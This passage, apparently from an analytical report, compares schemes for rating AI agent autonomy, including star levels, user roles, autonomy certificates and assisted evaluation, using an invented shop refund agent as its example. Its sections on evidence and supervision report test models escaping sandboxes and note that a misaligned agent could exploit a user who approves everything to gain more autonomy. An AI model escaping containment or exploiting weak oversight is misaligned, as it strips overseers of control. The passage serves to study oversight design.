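| Reach | Yes | Only through the risk of a task | Partly, through environmental interaction |
| Reversibility | Yes, as the line between levels 4 and 5 | Not an axis | Not a dimension |
| Open environment | Only as local or external | Yes, as an axis | Yes, through environmental interaction |
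| Memory and run length | No | Partly, through the share of time people spend | Yes, through temporal coherence |
| Number of agents | No | Yes, through mission complexity | Not a dimension |

### In defence of the stars

The star scale was arguably never meant to cover all this. It first appeared in the launch post for a programming library, so its intended readers were presumably developers choosing a design. A developer deciding between a fixed branch, a tool call and a loop needs clear steps at the bottom of the scale, and it hardly matters to them that finished coding agents all end up at the top.

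Measuring only one property also has advantages. A rater can assign the stars by reading the code, without running the agent, building a test set or exposing a real system to mistakes. The rating stays valid when another company installs the same agent with different passwords and permissions, even though these could completely change which systems the agent can reach. Mitchell and colleagues don't claim that the stars describe everything, and they list other features alongside the scale, including the number of agents, where an agent can act, what tools it has and how much initiative it takes.

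This defends the scale well as a design aid, but less well when a buyer or regulator sees only the stars. Mitchell and colleagues' list has no levels, so two raters could describe the same agent in ways that are hard to compare. It also omits reversibility and memory.

For most purposes, the easiest improvement is to list the agency level next to the stars, along with the action that decided it. Build C's entry would then read "two stars; agency level 5, for `issue_refund`", and build E's "four stars, loops; agency level 2, no network connection". The two numbers don't always produce a ranking. Build D ranks above build C because it has more stars and the same agency level, but build E has more stars than either and a lower agency level. To rank all three, the shop would have to decide how much extra control for the model is as worrying as the power to send money.

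## Whether more stars mean more risk

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people increase with an agent's level. If they are right, the shop should worry more about build E, which writes its own code, than about build C, which can send money.

### The argument in steps

1. Agents can be more or less autonomous, and the star levels put them in order.
2. At each higher level, people cede more control to the system.
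3. The more control people cede, the more risks arise.
4. At four stars, the agent is fully autonomous. Developers no longer control what code it runs, so it might override human control.
5. Fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit to set against this.
6. Nobody should therefore develop them.

The control column in the star table supports step 2, and a review of 14 values supports step 3. The move from "riskier" to "do not build" depends mostly on step 4. In the January 2025 blog post, Hugging Face wrote that agents that write code beyond the developer's options "will be endowed with the ability to override all human control". The paper makes the weaker claim that complete freedom to write and run code creates the potential for this. That is easier to defend, because a script without a network connection or any passwords may have no means of overriding anyone.

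Mitchell and colleagues also consider whether agency might be worth having for its own sake. Philosophers usually explain agency through beliefs, desires and acting for reasons, and AI systems are not known to have such mental states. The researchers conclude that nothing in the philosophy of agency points to a benefit that would offset the risks.

### Fourteen values

For step 3, the researchers collected statements about what agents are, what they can do, and what good or harm they might cause, from sources including industry surveys, case studies of deployed systems and news articles. They picked out recurring selling points, listed values for which the literature mentioned benefits or risks, and reasoned about what happens to each value as the level rises. They offer the list as a starting point and don't claim it is complete.

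Some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level. The table shows these separately from the effect of a higher level.

| Value | Risk as the level rises | Present at every level | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Rises | Yes | Errors carry over into later steps |
| Consistency | Rises | Yes | People determine less of what happens |
| Flexibility | Rises | No | The agent can connect to more systems |
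| Humanlikeness | Rises | Yes | No reason specific to higher levels |
| Privacy | Rises | No | More breaches can happen outside human control |
| Safety | Rises | No | The agent can create processes outside the guardrails |
| Security | Rises | No | New code can cause unforeseen breaches |
| Trust | Rises | Yes | People trust a system whose other risks are growing |
| Truthfulness | Rises | Yes | The agent has more say over what counts as true in its environment |
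| Assistiveness | Mixed | No | More help, but possible job losses and over-reliance |
| Efficiency | Mixed | No | More work done, but more errors to find and fix |
| Equity | Mixed | Yes | Agents might replace workers or help to retain them |
| Relevance | Mixed | No | Better-fitting results, but they may reinforce a user's biases |
| Sustainability | Mixed | Yes | New environmental solutions, but models use energy and water |

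Nine values are marked as having rising risk and five as mixed. Humanlikeness is marked as rising, but its risk could be called constant because, according to the paper, even a simple processor can seem uncannily human and all levels carry this value's benefits and risks. The paper's appendix appears to list humanlikeness as mixed and equity as rising, which reverses both marks but leaves the totals unchanged.

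The totals mean little because they depend on how the researchers divided up the list. Trust gets a rising mark because of growing problems with flexibility, accuracy, consistency, privacy, safety, security and truthfulness, which all have their own rows. Without trust and humanlikeness, the score would be seven to five. A single severe safety risk could also matter more than all five mixed values together, as the researchers suggest by singling out safety.

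The reasons are more informative than the count, and the one for accuracy is among the best. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and it never corrects one. A run of 20 steps is then free of errors only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). This risk comes directly from the loop, which the third star stands for.

But a loop can also reduce errors, since an agent that sees the result of a step can sometimes correct a mistake. Tools can help too. Hugging Face's January post lists a potential benefit of agents grounded in trusted data, which is that they can be more accurate than a model working alone. For example, build D can check the courier's record before deciding on a refund, while build A can only draft a reply from what the customer wrote. Accuracy could therefore just as well have gone in the mixed group.

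The paper doesn't measure how often agents at any level cause harm. The marks are its authors' reasoned judgements, and another team might have assigned some of them differently. These limits don't invalidate the argument, because companies had only recently begun to market these agents, and waiting for harm statistics is a poor policy if the harm might be catastrophic. But the claim that "risks increase with autonomy" is a hypothesis with reasons behind it, although the paper says its analysis "reveals" this.

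The paper's main historical example is a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. A program that only displays a model's warning to an officer would get zero stars. The example strongly supports keeping a person between a machine's output and an irreversible act, but that applies to build C, which has two stars, as much as to build E, which has four.

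### Two ways to cede control

Steps 2 and 3 conflate two kinds of control that people can give up. Mitchell and colleagues warn about the control that "a user cedes", but their levels describe what the developer's code lets the model decide. A user can stop supervising an agent without anyone changing its code. Developers can also choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues.

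Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops). They relied less on approving each action beforehand and more on stepping in during the work, and the star rating does not measure either change.

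Treating the two together has some merit, though. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on its models, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. One likely explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, an agent that loops will often have a less attentive user, even though nothing in its code requires this.

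Step 3 is more plausible if it is narrowed to say that giving the model more control adds ways for things to go wrong when the model, the tools and the supervision stay the same. Build C can issue at most one refund per complaint. Build D, with a cap of 20 steps, could issue up to 20 if its model kept requesting them.

Even then, more ways to fail don't necessarily mean more harm on average. Suppose build C issues 20 wrong refunds in 100 complaints. Build D investigates first and issues only four, but in one further case it gets stuck and pays the same customer ten times. Build D makes fewer wrong payments in total, 14, but its worst case is ten times as bad. The shop would probably prefer build D with a limit of one refund per order, which would remove the worst case without changing the star rating.

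### New code and the sandbox

How well step 4 works depends on which of the paper's two definitions of full autonomy is used. The narrower one requires code beyond the developer's constraints, so it is almost true by definition that the developer can't contain the agent. The table's definition covers every code agent, so the argument also needs the premise that developers can't rely on a sandbox for containment.

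Recent experience gives that premise some support. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from a security incident in July that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, places further barriers around the sandbox, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, but it doesn't claim that its sandboxes are impossible to breach.

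This supports Mitchell and colleagues' argument where the model is highly capable. It is much weaker evidence about a shop that uses a modest model to compare dates in an order file. The same sandbox might contain one model but not another, even though both would get the same number of stars. The damage from an escape would also depend on what the model could reach outside the sandbox.

The line between three and four stars is also less sharp than step 4 implies. Mitchell and colleagues point out in their own discussion of safety that an agent with access to a graphical interface can act much as its user can, without setting off warning systems. Their examples are deleting files, impersonating the user on social media and buying things with a stored credit card. A three-star browser agent could do any of these without writing any code.

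The appendix goes further and says that, for multi-step agents, complex interaction risks "become impossible to predict or prevent". This is probably an overstatement. If it were true, it would be hard to see why the researchers recommend stopping only at the next level. Build D has four listed tools, and the shop can prevent a large loss by putting a limit in the refund function.

### The case for highly autonomous agents

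Mitchell and colleagues reply to two opposing views. One, implicit in most writing on agents according to them, doesn't use levels. They answer that this has caused confusion, and that levels help developers and users identify the kind of agent that is especially problematic. This is a good argument for having a scale, but it doesn't establish the level at which developers should stop.

Supporters of the other view favour building fully autonomous agents. Some hope to learn about human intelligence by building a complete artificial agent, and some think strong AI could offset human error and irrationality. Others hold that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous if anyone achieved it. Supporters of artificial general intelligence expect it to help with problems such as climate change and hunger and to bring large economic gains. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if people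 do develop it, they should always keep some control over it. This mostly restates their conclusion. Someone who thinks human control itself causes errors would want to know why the errors it prevents outweigh those it causes.

The paper claims to have found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, but its appendix lists benefits at the top level for six values. These benefits include the complete automation of complex processes and potential breakthroughs on environmental problems. The claim may mean that no benefit is large or certain enough to justify the risk. That position is defensible, but it requires weighing the benefits against the harms, which the paper doesn't do in any detail.

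A second paper reaches nearly the same conclusion about a different kind of system. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-level scheme from 1990. At the first level, a system achieves objectives that someone has set. At the second, it adapts to changes in its environment, and at the third, it develops its own objectives. The paper defines a system as fully autonomous if it is at the third level and lacks responsible human oversight. Build E doesn't meet this definition, because the shop sets its objective and a clerk reads the result. A three-star system that chose its own objectives and pursued them using only listed tools might meet it. The agreement between the two papers therefore supports a ban on four-star agents less than their titles suggest.

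Adewumi and colleagues give 12 arguments for their position and reply to six against it. The most practical objection is that people are a bottleneck. If autonomous AI can speed up progress in many areas, every wait for a person delays the benefits. Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people would make them redundant, and that they would lose autonomy and their sense of being valued. These losses are real, but supporters of autonomous AI could accept them and still think that curing a disease five years sooner matters more.

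Another objection draws on Kant, for whom acting autonomously means acting on universal moral principles rather than desires. On this view, an autonomous agent would have to be ethical. Adewumi and colleagues answer that people are supposedly autonomous and still wage wars and discriminate. A Kantian could reply that people who do these things are not acting autonomously. But then the objection is no reason to think actual products are safe, because a system can run code or choose its own objectives without being autonomous in Kant's sense.

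Anthropic makes a more modest case and objects only to one form of control. It argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that it matters more whether people can monitor an agent and step in. It also thinks that existing models could handle more autonomy than users give them. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

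Anthropic sells the product and used Claude to judge which sessions had succeeded. The figures also don't measure harm, and an agent that completes more tasks can still do more damage on the ones it gets wrong. But the point about approvals doesn't depend on the figures. Mitchell and colleagues want people to be able to say "no" to a system, and a clerk who approves 200 refunds without reading them has that ability formally but not in practice.

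### Thresholds based on what a model can do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, instead sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, called High and Critical. OpenAI says it doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

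Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can independently find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By September OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* named Astra the first model to meet the threshold.

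The September announcement describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", without a person guiding each step. A model would almost certainly need a loop to do this, and probably the ability to run code. So the threshold is about how well the model would perform in a highly permissive program, which is largely assumed, while the star scale rates how permissive the program is, taking the model as given.

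Each approach can distinguish between agents that the other rates the same. EconoTimes reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are both rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks, but only Astra has reached High for AI self-improvement. A coding agent that runs its model's code in a loop gets four stars with either model. A program that prints Astra's summaries of customer complaints gets zero stars, although Astra is still rated Critical for cybersecurity.

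Such policies can also cover autonomy, but as a capability of the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* cites a version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that treated "low-level autonomous capabilities" as a sign of significantly higher risk. Adding an approval step might stop an agent from using such a capability, but it wouldn't remove the capability.

Performance thresholds also have gaps. They are set for severe harm, so they don't help the shop with build C, which could send money to the wrong customers even with a model far below High. They also depend on the company's own tests and decisions. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. The thresholds may also change. In May 2026 the framework was still the foundation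 of the company's approach to severe risks, according to OpenAI (2026), but by August the company was rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

At the top level, Mitchell and colleagues would have developers stop, while OpenAI continues if it judges its safeguards sufficient. In OpenAI's November account, that judgement depends on the model's capabilities and access, which correspond roughly to performance and reach.

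### Evidence from agents in use

A direct test of whether more stars mean more risk would compare how often agents at each level cause harm. Anthropic has published a less direct study of 998,481 tool calls that its customers' software made through the public interface. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk, meaning how much harm could follow if something went wrong. It scored autonomy separately, based on whether the agent seemed to be acting independently or following explicit instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

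| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing fixes in live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Routine checks on a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

An agent that moves chemicals on explicit instructions scores higher for risk than one that checks a server all night on its own. This fits the view that the kind of action matters a great deal. But Anthropic picked these groups as examples of high risk or high autonomy, so they don't show how the two are related overall. One group, which involved disguised attempts to steal access keys, scored high on both, with 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes many such cases were security tests.

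Most of the traffic looked harmless. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and a person seemed to be involved in 73%. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which Safin and Balta might have counted as easy to correct.

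The scores are a model's estimates of possible harm, not records of actual harm. They cover one company's models, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. Anthropic couldn't link separate calls into complete runs, so a series of harmless-looking steps with a bad result would have scored as harmless. It found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, which makes the 73% an upper limit. Since the study didn't record program structure, nobody can sort its results by star rating.

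The counts of real incidents that Adewumi and colleagues cite don't isolate the effect of autonomy. These OECD figures, based on media reports, show AI incidents staying below 100 for about seven years and then rising to over 600 after February 2023. Adewumi and colleagues take this as a sign that fully autonomous AI would bring still more incidents. The figures end in January 2024 and cover AI of every kind. ChatGPT had come out a few months before the rise began, so many more people were using AI and many more journalists were writing about it.

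In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems, and California sued OpenAI over at least 80 alleged escapes, according to Free Press Journal and EconoTimes. These cases show that a developer's limits can fail with a highly capable model, which is the danger Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. But they can't show that the fourth star was responsible, because the models were also unusually capable and test conditions can differ from ordinary use. Developers sometimes lower safeguards in tests to see what a model can do.

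The number of escapes also means little without the number of runs. If 90% of a company's test runs used four-star agents, those agents would account for about 90% of the escapes even if every level were equally dangerous. To measure the effect of the star level alone, a company would have to give the same model the same tasks and permissions in programs at different levels, and report harmful actions per thousand runs at each level.

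## Rating the user's role separately

Engineers were rating how people and machines share work decades before anyone built agents on language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how operators control undersea vehicles from a distance, set out ten levels of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) also used ten. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts first and then always informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The 2000 paper applied the levels separately to four kinds of function: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In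 the shop, a refund agent could gather the facts about a parcel by itself and leave the choice of refund to a clerk, so a single level for the whole job would average two very different arrangements.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* has half as many levels and names each one after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | Control the user keeps | Sign of this level |
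|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work, and starts or approves every action | The agent does nothing until the user calls on it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Can take over the agent's work, or hand over her own, at any time | The agent works on its own tasks, and the user can edit the results directly |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and asks for changes | The agent does most of the planning, and asks open questions about what the user knows or prefers |
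| 4 | Approver | Approves or rejects important actions, and can set in advance which ones need approval | The agent stops only for approval or when it is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and has an emergency off switch | The user has no other way to affect the work |

Build D, the shop's agent that works on a complaint until it closes the case, could be at any of these levels with the same model and the same four tools. Suppose a clerk passes it a complaint about a late parcel.

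- As an operator, she decides how to investigate. She asks the agent to find out when the parcel arrived, reads the answer, and tells it to refund £15.
- As a collaborator, she shares a case file with the agent. It traces the parcel while she phones the customer, and she can correct its notes or finish the case herself.
- As a consultant, she leaves the investigation to the agent. It finds that the parcel was nine days late and asks how much the shop should refund for a delay like that. She can answer or request changes, but she can't edit the case.
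- As an approver, she sees a proposed refund of £15 and clicks yes or no. She has told the agent beforehand that refunds under £10 don't need her.
- As an observer, she can read in the log that the agent refunded £15. If it starts paying the wrong people, all she can do is switch it off.

The developer does have to change the orchestration code, for example by adding an editing screen at level 2 or an approval gate at level 4. A gate doesn't affect the star rating, but the operator role might. If the clerk names each tool herself, the model's output no longer determines whether the loop continues, so build D drops from three stars to two. If she instead hands over a sub-task, such as tracing the parcel, and the model's output determines how many lookups to run, the build keeps its three stars. Changing the user's role therefore doesn't require a different model or different tools, but it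 can change the control flow.

Consultants and approvers are the easiest roles to confuse, because the agent stops and waits for the user in both cases. Feng, McDonald and Zhang give the example of an agent about to write a report. At level 3 (consultant), it asks what the user wants from the report, whereas at level 4 (approver), it has already chosen a short document with bullet points and asks the user to confirm. A rater has to look at what the agent asks as well as whether it pauses.

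A product's name does not indicate its level. In the paper's examples from June 2025, OpenAI's Operator is at level 2, where the user is a collaborator. Microsoft Copilot is at level 1, Google's Gemini Deep Research is at level 3, and the coding agent Devin is at level 4. The two examples at level 5, Voyager and The AI Scientist, are research systems.

It can also be unclear whose role to rate. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If the shop feeds complaints straight into build D, the user is arguably the customer, who shouldn't approve his own refund. If another agent passes on the complaint, that agent is the user and might also be the approver. In that case, a level 4 rating doesn't mean that a person checks the refunds, so the record should state who has the role.

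The levels also assume that users lose their controls in a fixed order. Suppose build D never stops to ask anything, but the clerk can take over any case in progress. She has a collaborator's control over an agent that behaves as if she were an observer. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, avoids this problem by treating automation and human control as separate dimensions, and recommends high levels of both. Safin and Balta keep the five roles but let the observer intervene, so their "level 5" is less drastic. It is safest to list the user's actual controls next to the level.

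### Autonomy as a design decision

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* mainly argues that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and environment. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a much weaker one work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang illustrate this with one agent and one request. The agent uses a frontier model that can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the user wants to understand the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code while the user does the research. At level 5 it returns a finished report, with figures. These examples are hypothetical, so they show that one agent could work at every level but not that it would do equally well at each.

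They don't think more autonomy is always better. The operator role suits high-stakes work that requires expertise, and the collaborator role suits people who want to learn a skill. The approver role suits work with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, where the agent's actions have no outside effects, and for material so complex that a user's corrections would make the result worse.

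Safin and Balta object that autonomy and agency (by which they mean something close to reach) are coupled in practice. The more an agent works alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so developers have to limit what it can do if they want reliable results. They sketch curves connecting combinations of autonomy and agency that are equally workable, without claiming to know the curves' exact shape. An agent that changes official records only on a person's command is workable, and so is one that scans new legislation unsupervised but only posts briefings to an internal page. An agent that files procurement contracts without sign-off would be the most valuable and the hardest to deploy.

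The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe the choices open to a developer and accept that capability can influence autonomy, while Safin and Balta describe which of those choices are likely to work.

### Autonomy certificates

If developers decide how autonomous an agent is, other people need a way to find out what they decided. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to a specific combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. The agent would carry the certificate in its metadata, where other developers and agents could read it.

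To get a certificate, a developer would give an outside body a copy of the agent, deployed privately for testing, and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The outside body could be a government institute such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. It would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a new version of the agent or the case.

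Any change to the agent's technical specifications or environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, a new tool that edits a database creates new situations in which the agent might need approval. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard gives it and its user new tasks to divide. If the certificate became invalid, the developer would have to repeat the procedure, although the outside body could speed it up for minor changes. The shop would need a renewal whenever it changed build D's model, prompt or tools, which could be several times a year.

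The certificate would also limit the settings the developer can offer, because it states a maximum level. A shop with a level 4 certificate couldn't let its clerks turn build D into a level 5 agent by switching off every approval and question. It would have to remove that option or apply for level 5.

"No higher" is hard to prove by testing. Suppose build D asks for approval in all 100 independent test complaints that call for it. It could still miss about 3% of approvals in the long run, since a build with that rate would have roughly a one in 20 chance of no misses in 100 runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For a shop with 2,000 such refunds a month, that could mean 60 payments without approval. If the gate is in the orchestration code, reading the code would be stronger evidence than another 100 runs.

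Certificates might still improve on the way companies set safety thresholds. Some policies treat it as a warning sign if a model can do a task autonomously, such as generating its own revenue. Feng, McDonald and Zhang compare a level 5 agent that does this alone with a level 4 agent that needs one click from its user. A pass-or-fail test of independence would separate the two, even though they carry similar risks in practice. This is a good argument for recording how much help an agent needed, even if nobody issues certificates.

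They also expect certificates to help developers combine agents. If every agent in a system is at level 1, they all wait for someone to give them work. If every agent is at level 5, they may communicate so little that people find the system hard to steer or debug.

### Assisted evaluation

An outside body would need a way to check the level a developer claims. A benchmark score isn't enough, because a developer can change an agent's autonomy without changing its capabilities. Reading the code takes little effort, but Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out that it doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent does benchmark tasks with a user standing by to help. The user, who can be a person or another AI agent, keeps a log of the help given.

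To test build D, the tester might first take 100 complaints with known correct outcomes and set a threshold of 80%. All the figures in this example are invented.

1. The agent works without help and gets 62% right. If it had reached 80%, the tester would have rated it level 5.
2. The clerk now approves or rejects each proposed refund. When she rejects one, the agent can try again. The score rises to 74%, which is still too low.
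3. The clerk also answers questions, for example about what the shop pays for late parcels. The score rises to 86%, so the tester stops.
4. The tester reads the clerk's log and compares her part with the descriptions of the five roles. She was a consultant, so build D gets level 3.

An agent that failed again would go through further rounds with the user as collaborator and then as operator. Since a level 1 rating takes five rounds, Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest starting at the expected level and then giving the agent more or less help.

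Suppose the shop replaces the model with a better one and keeps the same approval rules. The new version gets 84% right in the first round.

| Help from the clerk | Original model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 84% |
| Approvals | 74% | Not needed |
| Approvals and consultation | 86% | Not needed |
| Resulting level | 3 | 5 |

The test now puts Build D at level 5, where the user can only watch the agent or switch it off. But the clerk still has to approve refunds. The shop changed the agent's capability but not the design of its autonomy, so the test must partly measure capability. This is a problem for the paper's central claim that capability and autonomy are separable.

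The first round is also hard to run on an agent with an approval gate. If nobody answers its requests, build D can't issue a refund and will fail most cases however good its model is. The tester has to approve everything automatically or remove the gate, and either change overrides the design the test is supposed to rate.

The opposite error is more dangerous. If the shop kept the original model but removed every gate and question, build D would run unsupervised and get 38% of its cases wrong. Its design would be level 5, but the test could still rate it level 3 because it needs that much help to reach 80%. A manager who saw "level 3" might assume that somebody was being consulted.

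The result also depends on the threshold. With the original model, build D would be at level 4 if the tester required 70%, and at level 5 if she required 60%. The five roles don't indicate which threshold is right.

The standby user's skill matters too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a comparison that adjusted for the kind and value of the work, 15% of sessions ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 28–33% when the user was rated intermediate or higher. If the same holds for refunds, an experienced clerk might bring build D above 80% with approvals alone, which would put it at level 4 instead of level 3.

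Assisted evaluation measures the least help an agent needs to meet a given standard, which is a sensible basis for the maximum level on a certificate. The better model would then be certified to work with less supervision, whether or not the shop uses that permission. But the test can't establish how much supervision the agent's design provides.

### A test of the design itself

A test of the design should give the same result if only the model's skill at the task improves. How far this is possible depends on what makes the agent stop. Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, where the agent pauses at a fixed step whatever it has produced, from escalation, where the agent decides when to stop, for example because its confidence in an answer is too low.

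A tester can evaluate a checkpoint without using the model. She could replace build D's model with a script that requests 40 refunds, half of them above the £10 limit. If the code stops those 20 and allows the other 20, the checkpoint works as designed, and it will work the same way with any model whose requests have to pass through it.

The tester should also try each of the user's controls by rejecting a refund, changing the amount, trying to take over the case, and leaving a request unanswered for a day. The last test is easy to forget. If build D pays after a day without a reply, the clerk has only a limited time to veto the refund, as at level 6 of the old ten-level scale, and calling her an approver would overstate her control.

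Escalation is harder to test because whether the agent stops to ask depends on the model. A strong model may ask less often because it can find the answer itself, or because it guesses more often. The tester can tell these apart with complaints that no model could settle from the available information. For example, a customer might want compensation for a ruined birthday when the shop has no policy on birthdays. An agent that is meant to consult the clerk should ask about all such cases, however capable its model is.

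Even this test may rightly give a different result when the model changes. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, so part of the design is in the model. A rater can separate design from capability almost completely if an agent's supervision consists mainly of checkpoints, but has to rate the model and the code together if the agent relies on the model to ask questions when needed.

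### How much people supervise agents in use

What users do can differ from the role a design gives them. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy in practice has some of the most detailed measurements of what users do. It draws on two samples from late 2025 and early 2026: interactive Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic could follow from start to finish, and nearly a million separate tool calls by its customers' software. The measures for Claude Code include how long it works before stopping, how often users let it act without approval, how often they interrupt it, and how often it stops to ask.

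The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns have grown. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

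Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth across model releases, and argues that capability alone would have produced sharp jumps. This gives the design thesis some support, since something other than the model must have contributed. But the figures are seven-day averages, which would blur a jump, and they don't separate the effects of users' trust, harder tasks and product improvements.

Turn length is also a rough measure of supervision, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes sooner even if the user pays no more attention. Anthropic has since released a mode that produces output 2.5 times as fast. If turn length depended only on output speed, that mode would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes without changing the user's role.

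Approvals and interruptions are closer to the five roles. By default, Claude Code requires approval for every action. Experienced users turn this off more often than new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more. An experienced user who lets the agent run and sometimes steps in doesn't fit any of the five roles well, because she has stopped approving actions but still has far more control than an observer with an off switch.

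Users interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. A rising interruption rate is therefore evidence that users are paying attention, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes they caught.

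The agent often stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reasons were:

| Reason for stopping | Share | Closest role for the user |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Consultant |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Unclear |
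| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Consultant |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | Approver |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | Approver |

The shares are Anthropic's, but the roles in the last column are an interpretation. By this reading, the user was a consultant in about half the stops and an approver in about a quarter. Someone who rated Claude Code only by its approval setting would miss the consultant stops. The shares don't show that the stops were useful, and Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

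Anthropic's later study of 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 measured who made the decisions. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to itself. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The typical user is therefore close to an operator or collaborator in planning but has handed over most of the execution. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's advice to rate different functions separately seems to suit coding agents well.

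The division of decisions also affected how much the agent did between prompts. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. The average was about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. Expert users got about 12 actions from each prompt and novices about five. A long stretch without a prompt may therefore be a sign of good instructions rather than neglect.

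Both studies probably overstate how closely people supervise agents in general, because their Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person is present by definition. According to the later study, non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity, and users who only observe, or don't observe at all, are most likely to be found there. However, the tool-call data could miss some supervision, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

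Most of Anthropic's own detailed evidence comes from a single coding product, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of work. Software is unusually easy to supervise from a distance because a user can run the code and see whether it works, while checking a legal argument may take as much expertise as writing one. Anthropic also cites a survey by Pan and colleagues (2025), which found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people.

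Neither study measured whether users read what they approved. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list this as an open problem for level 4, where a bored user may approve everything, and a misaligned agent could exploit that to gain more autonomy. The shop could test this by mixing 20 deliberately wrong refunds, with payments disabled, into a month of build D's requests. A clerk who rejects 18 of them is acting as an approver. If she approves 18, the shop is getting little more protection than it would at level 5, even though build D is designed for level 4.

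## Deciding who is responsible, and comparing the frameworks

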